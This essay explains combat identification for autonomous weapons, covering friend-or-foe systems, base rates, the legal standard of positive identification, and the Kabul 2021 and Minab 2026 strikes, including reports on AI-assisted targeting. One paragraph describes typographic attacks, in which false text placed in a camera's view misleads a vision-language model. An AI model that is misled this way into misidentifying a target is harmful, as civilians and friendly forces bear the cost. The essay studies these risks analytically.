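# Deceived Targeting and Positive Identification: What Evidence Should an Autonomous Weapon Need Before It Fires?

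## How a weapon or its crew decides what a target is

Combat identification covers all the methods an armed force uses to tell friends, enemies and neutrals apart in battle. They include a gunner's look through a sight, the coded radio question an air-defence crew sends to an approaching aircraft, and the software in a missile that compares a radar echo with a library of known targets. When these methods fail, the force may hit its own side or an ally (fratricide, or friendly fire), hit civilians, or waste a weapon on a decoy, an object the enemy made to pass for a real target.

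Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, about 24 percent. A House committee then requested a study of remedies, which the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that advised Congress on technology, published as *Who Goes There* (1993). Friendly fire accounted for 12 percent or more of casualties where good medical records survived from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, though military writers had usually put the share at 2 percent. Misidentification also lay behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in the Afghan operations covered by one analysis, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. Human operators made most of those mistakes.

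An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It has the same problem, and often nobody looks at the object before the weapon fires.

### From detection to attack

Soldiers call the steps that end in an attack the kill chain, or the detect-to-engage sequence. The first step, detection, establishes only that something is there. It may appear as a blip on a radar screen, a warm blob in a thermal sight, or movement among the trees.

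The system then opens a track, its running record of one detected object, and adds each new position and any identity a person or program has assigned. A track is good evidence because it includes the object's history. If a surveillance radar has followed an aircraft since it took off from an enemy airfield, few people would dispute whose it is. But when that aircraft flies close to a friendly one, the radar may stop showing two separate objects, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted, and after they part the hostile label can end up on the friendly one.

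Classification narrows down what an object is, from whether it is a rock or a vehicle, to whether it runs on wheels or tracks, to whether it is a tank or a troop carrier and who built it. Identification then determines whose side it is on. In the Gulf War, the Syrians, who were American allies, had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, and the Iraqis flew some of the same French-made aircraft as the French. A crew could classify such a tank or aircraft correctly and still not know whether to shoot.

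Identifying a target as hostile does not automatically lead to an attack. An air-defence unit may hold fire because an enemy aircraft is out of range. A tank gunner may leave a distant enemy alone because a nearer one is more dangerous. The decision also depends on rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, where and against what a force may use its weapons. Many of these rules require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military one.

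The attack itself is the least troublesome step, because modern weapons nearly always go where the crew aims them. In the vast majority of fratricides, the crew aimed at the wrong target.

A crew identifies a target from what it observes and from what it knows, or should know, about the plan and the positions of friendly units. Armies call this knowledge situational awareness. The Office of Technology Assessment described a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide disappeared entirely if the forces had either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or perfect identification devices. In the real cases it reviewed, fratricide usually followed a series of mistakes, and correct information at any one step could have prevented it. Bad navigation, poor communication or weak fire discipline was at fault at least as often as misidentification.

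### Which steps a machine may take

Machines have performed parts of this sequence since May 1943, when the US Navy's "Fido" torpedo first steered itself towards the sound of a German submarine. Nearly every step can now be automated in nearly every kind of weapon. The kinds of weapon differ in who or what selects the target.

In a human-operated weapon, a person decides what the target is. The US Department of Defense policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one that attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The machine may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile to the target. The operator therefore makes the decision, but much of the evidence for it may come from the machine. For example, an operator who approves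 an attack on a symbol marked "hostile" may be approving a classification that software produced a few seconds earlier.

A supervised weapon selects the target and fires by itself, while a person watches and can stop it. The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system and the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships both have such modes, because a large missile raid would overwhelm a crew working target by target. Supervision helps to the extent that the person has time to act and has information that the machine lacks. A person who sees only the machine's display has little basis for checking its choice of target.

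Once activated, an unsupervised autonomous weapon carries out every step alone. The US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when its sonar picked up a hostile submarine. CNAS rates the risk of a wrong attack as extremely low, because there were no civilians at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines lay and kept away. The mine's ability to recognize targets had little to do with it. A later American weapon, LOCAAS, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroyed whatever matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of a wrong attack was too high, particularly in wider or longer searches.

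An autonomous weapon searches for objects that match a target profile, which describes what it is to attack in terms a sensor can measure. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives shape, speed, direction and infrared or radar signature as examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Whoever activates the weapon approves the profile without knowing exactly what will match it, or when and where, so the human judgement comes before anyone has seen the object. Present practice limits the damage this can do. Militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. A human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, with mines the clear exception.

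Some weapons are hard to categorize in practice. The American firm Anduril's Altius drones can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, yet according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, operators have made the final call on each attack. The drone is therefore autonomous in its capability but not under the policy for its use. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether an operator has selected those tanks. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation as a "specific target group" but not a model of tank, which leaves the scattered formation somewhere in between. President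 Trump ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported.

### Cooperative and non-cooperative identification

Britain's first air-defence radars, the Chain Home stations, could detect German bombers early enough for fighters to meet them, but could not tell a German aircraft from a British one. According to European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022), the remedy was a transponder in each British aircraft that sent a coded reply when it detected a radar pulse, so the radar operator knew the aircraft was friendly. Identification friend or foe (IFF) still works on this principle, with a friendly aircraft's transponder giving the right reply to a coded radio question.

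Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a form of cooperative identification, meaning that it needs a reply or a signal from the object. Despite its name, it identifies only friends and leaves everything else unknown. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, provided the enemy cannot forge it. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because it may also be a neutral airliner with no military transponder, an ally with incompatible equipment, or a friend whose transponder has failed or holds the wrong codes. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that in most circumstances most shooters would hesitate to fire based on a missing reply.

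To find the enemies among the unknowns, a force needs non-cooperative identification, which relies only on an object's appearance, emissions or movement. The simplest method is to look through binoculars. Other methods recognize the frequency of an enemy radar, the sound of an engine or the fine structure of a radar echo. Unlike IFF, these methods can supply positive evidence that an object is an enemy, but they need data on every aircraft the force might meet, in each of its weapon loads and from every angle. They are also less reliable when both sides own the same equipment, although a good enough sensor can detect any differences in the engines, weapons or radios that two air forces fit to the same aircraft.

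Policy determines what happens to an object that stays unidentified. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the US Navy's wartime rule for defending aircraft carriers with NATO's plan for defending the skies over Europe. The Navy presumed an approaching aircraft hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat, because a carrier is a single, enormously valuable asset that one attacker can cripple if it gets through. NATO's defenders presumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had evidence against it, because an intruder that slipped past one layer of defense would meet the next. Even with identical sensors, the same silent aircraft would come under fire near the carrier and fly on over Germany. A weapon that follows the Navy's rule will attack some unidentified objects.

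### Two errors and the base rate

The carrier's defenders and NATO's fighter pilots feared different mistakes. A false positive is mistaking a friend, a civilian or a decoy for a target, and a false negative is failing to recognise a real target. With a given sensor, a force can usually make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. If a crew demands more evidence, it will fire on fewer friends but let more attackers through.

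Fear also affects how much evidence a crew needs before it fires. A crew that feels safe will wait until it is nearly certain, while a crew in immediate danger may need strong evidence that an object is *not* an enemy before it holds fire. A machine feels no fear, but its designers and commanders set how readily it fires, and they may reason the same way as a frightened crew.

How far anyone should trust an alarm depends on a third quantity, the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects that a system sees. An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how much it matters. Suppose that a system flags 95 percent of enemy missiles and only 1 percent of friendly aircraft, and that 1,000 friendly aircraft pass through its view for each missile. Then for each missile there are on average 0.95 correct alarms and 10 false ones, which is 1 percent of 1,000. The share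 of alarms that are real is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10) = 0.95 ÷ 10.95 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9 percent. Ten alarms in eleven point at a friend.

This can happen even when the machine is working properly. With ten friendly aircraft for each missile, about 90 percent of the same system's alarms would be correct, and with equal numbers, 99 percent would be. With 1,000 friendly aircraft for each missile, the false positive rate would have to drop from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand before even half the alarms were real. A test with as many targets as friends therefore overstates how reliable a system's alarms will be in a sky crowded with friendly aircraft. If silence on IFF were the only criterion, a transponder failure in one friendly aircraft out of a hundred would be enough to produce all ten of those false alarms.

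According to the Office of Technology Assessment, human eyesight and common sense already prevent most potential fratricides. The office judged that a device that is 90 percent reliable is adequate as a final check but would be "disastrous" as a replacement for them.

### Honest error and deception

All the errors described so far can happen without enemy deception, when a crew or machine misreads an object because of haste, a bad track, a worn sensor or expectation. These honest errors have patterns that a force can study. In US Army tank exercises, crews attacked friendly forces less often as the range shortened, but the rate rose again at very short range, in the confusion of a close fight. In training, air-defence gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

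Deception differs because an opponent chooses the conditions to cause the mistake, which undermines the arithmetic above. The 95 percent and the 1 percent describe how a system performed on the objects in its tests, and an opponent who learns which features the system relies on will alter them. Decoys also change the base rate. If an enemy sets out nine decoys for each real launcher, only one in ten apparent launchers is real. The Department of Defense lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon "failure", alongside human error and malfunction, and requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The requirement is sensible, but testers can try only the countermeasures that somebody has thought of.

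Four kinds of deception matter for autonomous weapons. One is hiding, which interferes with detection, the first step in identifying a target. Camouflage, smoke or cover keeps the sensor from registering the object, which produces a false negative.

An enemy can defeat identification by using decoys that imitate targets and draw fire, or by imitating a friend. An enemy aircraft that could give a valid IFF reply would pass as friendly and fly through the defences, which is why armed forces encrypt both the question and the reply.

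Altered appearance means changing how a real object looks, without hiding it, so that a recognition system puts it in the wrong class or in none. A person might see at once that a strangely painted truck is still a truck, but a program trained on photographs of ordinary trucks may not, because the painted truck is out of distribution, meaning unlike its training examples.

Misleading text is the newest of the four, since it needs a machine that can read. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text together, uses the lettering on a vehicle or a nearby sign as part of its evidence. Placing false words in the camera's view, which researchers call a typographic attack, may change how the model identifies the object. This could not affect the heat-seeking missile or the acoustic mine. False text can also fool human crews, but a soldier who reads "ambulance" on the side of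 a tank can still see the gun and doubt the label.

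## The rule of positive identification and two strikes on civilians

American ground troops in Iraq carried a pocket card that summarised their rules of engagement. It required positive identification (PID) before firing, and defined PID as a "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who lacked PID was to ask the next commander up. According to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019), the US military adopted the standard for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq to turn a general legal principle into something a soldier could apply. Pilots in the 1991 Gulf War had been under a similar order not to release a weapon unless they could positively identify the target.

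The definition concerns the target's legal status, which no sensor can observe. Schmitt and Schauss, two military lawyers, give the example of a man who carries a rifle towards an insurgent camp. He may belong to the group, or he may carry the rifle because the district is lawless and everyone does. A soldier with a perfect view of the man and the rifle would still have to infer which explanation was true.

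### The law on verification and doubt

The principle behind the card is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only against military objectives. Its main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A house where insurgents stored weapons last month qualifies only if they still use it or are going to use it again. An identification can therefore go out of date, which matters a good deal in the second strike below.

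Article 50 treats a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". When there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, Article 52 presumes that it is not in military use. Its examples are a place of worship, a house or other dwelling, and a school.

The United States never joined the Protocol, but it accepts most of these provisions as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and believe they must. For years it did not accept the rule on doubt. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, although it forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Schmitt and Schauss thought this denial was legally wrong. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the passage to require commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available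 at the time indicates that it is a military objective. The American position is now close to the Protocol's, though "indicates" does not specify how strong the information must be.

Lawyers judge a decision to attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a version of this test in the trial of Stanislav Galić, whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. To prove an unlawful attack on a civilian, prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. A manual on air and missile warfare, published by a group of experts in 2009, defines the relevant doubt as doubt that would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hold back. Under either wording, an honest mistake, even a tragic one, can be lawful, but not if no reasonable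 commander would have shared the mistaken belief.

### Where orders and law part, and why neither gives a number

A government may make its rules of engagement stricter than the law for reasons of policy. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" about the target, and near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt, for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. The law of war contains no such standard, so a pilot who fired on reasonable certainty in one of those operations could have broken orders without committing a war crime. But no order can make an unlawful attack lawful.

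Schmitt and Schauss complain that PID blurs this distinction. The word "positive" suggests that the law requires a fixed level of certainty, which it does not, and commanders also use the term for restrictions that are purely policy. Both have taught these rules to soldiers and report that the confusion is real. They conclude that the wide use of PID by American and allied forces does not show that the law requires any particular level of certainty.

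During the drafting of the Protocol, Australia proposed that a person whose status was in doubt should count as a civilian "until his status is otherwise established". Belgium and Britain wanted the presumption of civilian status to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both of these more exact wordings and left "doubt" undefined. Later texts differ on what the presumption covers. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine applies it to objects but not to people, while the manual on air and missile warfare applies it to people and has no specific presumption for objects.

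A percentage would have been hard to use anyway, because a rifleman cannot tell whether he is 85 or 95 percent sure, and nobody has a record of his past judgements to check him against. A machine can easily produce a number, but the base rate makes it easy to misread. States also classify their targeting protocols, so outsiders have to reconstruct the standard from the cases that went wrong. In *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis on targeting intelligence in the American, British and German forces, Marchant (2019) argues that better surveillance has tightened the standard expected of an attacker over two decades, but concedes that the position is "far from clear".

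### How much doubt is too much

Read literally, Articles 50 and 52 require an attacker to hold fire if there is any doubt at all. This reading has some merit, since the text puts no qualifier before "doubt". The drafters also debated lifting the presumption for buildings in zones where troops were in contact with the enemy, but Article 52 as adopted contains no such exception. A frightened or ambitious commander would also find it harder to justify breaking a rule that leaves no room for weighing doubt.

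Almost every attack involves some doubt, and no army has ever fought as if doubt ruled out an attack. Under Britain's military manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect war victims, says the standard must reflect the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do. It also says that nobody may automatically attack a person for looking dubious. The current disagreement is therefore about how the permitted doubt should vary with the circumstances.

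Schmitt and Schauss let it vary with the value of the target. The more an attack would achieve, the more uncertainty the attacker may accept. They express this as

V(DE) × P(DE) > V(UH) × P(UH).

The left side is the value of the desired effect multiplied by the probability of achieving it, and the right side is the weight of the unintended harm to civilians multiplied by its probability. The probability of achieving the effect is the product of three things: the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon kills or destroys what it hits, and how closely that destruction is tied to the effect the commander wants. For example, killing an insurgent leader achieves little if a deputy takes over the next day. The probability of harm is the chance that the identification is wrong multiplied by the chance that the weapon kills or destroys what it hits.

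A simplified case shows what the inequality implies. Suppose that the weapon is as likely to destroy a civilian object as a military one, that destroying a real target is sure to bring the desired effect, and that every misidentified object is civilian. The weapon's reliability then cancels from both sides, and the attack passes if

chance of correct identification > V(UH) ÷ (V(DE) + V(UH)).

If the harm of a mistake weighs nine times as much as the gain from a correct strike, the attacker must be more than 90 percent certain that the target is military. If the two weigh the same, the attacker must be more than 50 percent certain. If the gain weighs four times as much as the harm, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and the attacker may fire at something that is probably civilian.

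Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, and they accept that speculation can never justify an attack. But a one-in-five chance can rest on real evidence, and they say a valuable enough target may merit attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification". The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose rival view they describe, is much stricter. He always requires a reasonable belief that the person is a lawful target, and the evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it. Beyond that minimum, he requires stronger evidence when less is at stake. A soldier who sees three armed men may fire if he reasonably believes they are about to attack a much larger number of people. If the men are not threatening anyone at the moment, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level. Geoffrey Corn, another scholar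 they discuss, borrows graded standards from American search-and-seizure law, with a low threshold for military equipment and higher ones for civilian buildings and for civilians suspected of fighting.

The sliding scale describes what armed forces do more accurately than the literal reading does. But it needs Haque's floor to work as a rule, because otherwise the attacker's own estimate of the target's importance can override the Protocol's presumption. The scale also has a practical weakness, because the same people estimate both the target's value and the chance that they have identified it correctly, often within minutes and under threat, and fear can push both estimates up at once.

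### When every source agrees

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. He recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) that the platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Smoke from a burning ammunition cache drifted along the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

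This looks like a strong case by the standard on the pocket card, because three kinds of source agreed and Ramos trusted the men who were reporting. The account does not explain how each source went wrong, but the errors may have had a common cause. Men who know that the enemy is closing in are likely to assume the next movement they see is the enemy, and a gun team that hears the snipers' report looks where the snipers are looking.

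Agreement among sources is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group on a ridge has a one in five chance of being hostile, and that a report of "enemy" is four times as likely when the group is hostile as when it is friendly. The odds that the group is hostile start at 1 to 4. Three independent reports multiply those odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the odds rise only to 1 to 1, so a commander who treats the reports as independent will be 94 percent sure the group is hostile when there is an even chance that they are his own men.

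Ramos thinks that software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. In close ground combat, he would still leave the decision to a person, because a child crouched by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He admits that his own story complicates this argument, since people made every judgement in it.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from Islamic State's Afghan branch, known as ISIS-K, killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the evacuation. Three days later an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a house in the city. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American food charity, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

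The strike team expected another bombing. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, said afterwards that his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, and that a white Corolla came up repeatedly as part of the next attack. On the morning of the 29th, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K. Drones followed it for about eight hours. The New York Times later reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews with his colleagues, so what the watchers saw can be compared with what was happening.

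| What the watchers saw | How they read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at a suspect compound | The car in the intelligence reports | Ahmadi's work car, on the way to the office |
| The driver collecting a bag | Contact with an ISIS-K cell | A laptop from the home of the charity's local director |
| Stops around the city with other men | Preparations for an attack | Lifts for colleagues and office errands |
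| Men loading heavy containers with care | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's household |
| The car entering a courtyard near the airport | A last stop before the attack | Ahmadi coming home |

The car, the bag and the load of heavy containers were all real, and the error lay in what observers took each of them to prove. White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, so the match with the intelligence did very little to distinguish this driver from thousands of others. An aid worker was about as likely as a bomber to do what he did during the rest of the day. Eight hours of surveillance produced many observations that all seemed to agree, but nearly all of them depended on the suspicion formed that morning.

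When the car pulled into the courtyard, an operator made a quick scan and saw one adult man come to meet it. From this, the team judged with reasonable certainty that no women or children were in danger. The missile set off a second, larger blast, which officials took as proof that the car had held explosives. McKenzie later said that a propane tank was the most likely cause of the second blast. Analysts reported within minutes that civilians might have died, and within three hours that at least three children had, according to military documents that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the newspaper published its findings.

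The Air Force Inspector General, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the case and reported in November 2021. He found errors in execution, confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. The team had believed the car was an imminent threat, and he found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before launch, though Said thought only a viewer looking for the child would have noticed. He also believed that the intelligence had been about a real car, which the Americans never found. He recommended, among other things, procedures to counter confirmation bias in strike teams and a review of how they check for civilians before firing. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

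Said's legal conclusion follows from the reasonable-commander test, which excuses mistakes that a reasonable commander could have made. Whether this was such a mistake is debatable. The urgency was real, and there had been a bombing three days before. On Schmitt and Schauss's scale, the chance to prevent another such attack would justify a strike despite considerable doubt. But the team claimed reasonable certainty, which the evidence did not support. The team's sincerity is relevant to blame, but it is not evidence that the belief was true, and a strike team that asks only whether it is sure will tend to conclude that it is. It would have been more useful to ask what an innocent driver would have done differently that day, since for almost every row of the table he would have done the same thing.

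### Minab, 28 February 2026

The Kabul team watched its target for eight hours and misidentified it. In the strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, the Americans appear to have relied on a description about ten years out of date.

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, was hit on the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, while classes were in session. Minab's prosecutor put the dead at 156, including 120 pupils, and UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Early Iranian statements reported at least 175 deaths.

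The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force. Satellite images show that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and had an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website and had been active online for years, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents. None of this information reached the target list. In March 2026 The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the strike. According to the newspaper's account, as summarized in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), officers at Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data supplied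 by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

Bloomberg reported in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon inquiry, that an American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder describes a Los Angeles Times report with the same finding. A satellite picture from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly partisan newsletter that summarises Bloomberg's investigation at length, adds that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

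More reviewers might not have helped if they had all consulted the same record. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that, without comparing new and old satellite pictures, people who had the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Each reviewer could have relied on the same database, much as the later reports on the ridge in Khowst echoed the first one.

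### What is known about the part AI played

Central Command planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, software from the American firm Palantir that merges intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven cut hours or days of work to minutes, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

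Accounts of AI's role in the Minab strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human failing in wartime. The newspaper also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was used with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the Times report. By September, officials who spoke to Bloomberg were listing over-reliance on AI among the causes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for that data or for finding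 its defects.

The March and September accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong label was years old and came from people and their databases. The charge against AI concerns the next step, when staff worked at a pace that only software made possible and some assumed the software was also checking. No public evidence shows that an AI system classified the school as a military building or first proposed it as a target, but the Pentagon has published nothing that rules out either possibility.

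### What remains in dispute

Video showed a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting the buildings next to the school. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and said on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks. No American official has offered evidence for this. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost at once that the school had been hit.

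Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official attributed the delay since then to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the document until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of the account of how the school became a target therefore rests on unnamed officials, and outsiders can check only the dated satellite pictures.

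The sharpest dispute is over the law. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States struck the school and that this was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission found that American forces had acted recklessly, according to a Reuters report in Ynetnews (*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the idea that they hit it by accident while attacking the neighbouring base. That conclusion is compatible with the Pentagon's reported findings, because a force can deliberately aim at a building it mistakes for a barracks. The crime that the mission named, launching an indiscriminate attack, also differs from deliberately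 killing people known to be civilians.

The planners' honest belief in their database would be a defence only if they had also complied with Article 57, which requires all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows they did not, and that is hard to dispute on the reported facts. Most of the factors that excuse doubt under Schmitt and Schauss's approach, or under Britain's manual, were missing. No troops were under fire from the school, and a building cannot move, so taking a day to check the target again would have lost little beyond the surprise of the opening hours. A recent picture would have shown a playground, and schools are one of the few kinds of building that the Protocol's rule on doubt mentions by name. The Kabul strike was a mistake made under pressure about an ambiguous scene, whereas if the reports about Minab are right, anyone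 who looked would have found little ambiguity there.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. A person who approves a target in minutes, from the record that produced it, has verified little. According to Erfan, Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. To disqualify the Minab target, the function would have needed either a recent satellite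 image or access to the separate system where the analyst's note had been stored since 2019.

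## Technology for recognising friends, from 1991 to Kuwait in 2026

Recognising a friend should be easier than recognising a target. The planners of the Minab strike had to judge a building in another country from old records, but an armed force can paint its own vehicles and aircraft, fit them with transponders or have their crews report where they are. American forces have tried all three since the 1991 Gulf War, but friendly fire brought down three of their fighters in one morning in March 2026.

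### The Gulf War count

Friendly fire in the Gulf War killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 of the 467 who were hurt in combat. It accounted for 107 of 615 casualties, or about 17 percent. Garamone (1999), in *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, gives the same percentage and quotes Major Bill McKean, who ran a Pentagon trial of identification equipment. McKean said this happened because American weapons could kill from farther away than crews could tell friend from foe.

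The Pentagon's list of incidents, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted, supports McKean only in part. Ground forces killed 24 of the 35, and missiles and bombs from aircraft killed the other 11. In the worst incident, on 27 February, American tanks fired at night on five other American tanks and five infantry fighting vehicles, killing six soldiers and wounding 25. But no identification device would have saved the seven Marines who died when a missile malfunctioned in flight and hit their vehicle, or the soldier who died when an artillery shell burst too early.

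The 24 percent share of deaths also reflects how few Americans the Iraqis killed and how accurately investigators could count. Only American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a trace on whatever they hit, so investigators could quickly test a vehicle to learn who had destroyed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* notes that the tally was far more accurate than in past wars. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, concludes that the problem was no worse in absolute terms than before. Some analysts preferred to compare the 35 friendly-fire deaths with the 20,000 or more enemy dead, which gives a rate well under 1 percent. That comparison makes sense in a war of attrition against an equal, but the United States was sure to win this war, so it was more useful to know what was killing its soldiers, and friendly fire was a major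 cause.

Of the 35 dead, 28 were in vehicles. This encouraged people who wanted a technical remedy, because a vehicle can carry a device much more easily than a soldier on foot can.

### Markings, beacons and a transponder for tanks

The cheapest way to identify friendly vehicles is to mark them. Coalition crews in 1991 painted an inverted V on their vehicles, and some units had small infrared lamps visible through night-vision goggles. A mark is evidence of a friend if the shooter can see it and the enemy has not copied it. The absence of a visible mark proves very little, because dust, darkness or the angle of view can hide one. A tank gunner's thermal sight detects heat at longer wavelengths than goggles use, so it may not show a lamp that is obvious to a pilot wearing goggles. An enemy with goggles can also see the lamp.

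After the war the US Army chose a question-and-answer device, the Battlefield Combat Identification System, for its ground vehicles, which had never had one. The gunner's set would send a coded question on millimetre waves, a kind of short radio wave, and a friendly vehicle would reply. In an Army monograph, Larsen warned that the Army planned to buy only 1,520 sets, so commanders would have to decide which units went without.

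A device of this kind is of little use until nearly every friendly vehicle has it. Suppose a battlefield has 100 friendly and 100 enemy vehicles, and half the friendly ones carry a working set. Fifty friends and 100 enemies stay silent, so one silent vehicle in three is a friend. If 95 of the friends have a working set, the share falls to 5 in 105, or about one in twenty. The first sets that an army buys therefore protect the vehicles that carry them but make silence only slightly more informative. They may also increase the danger to unequipped friends if gunners treat silence as proof that a vehicle is an enemy. The Army dropped the system in the early 2000s, mainly because of its cost.

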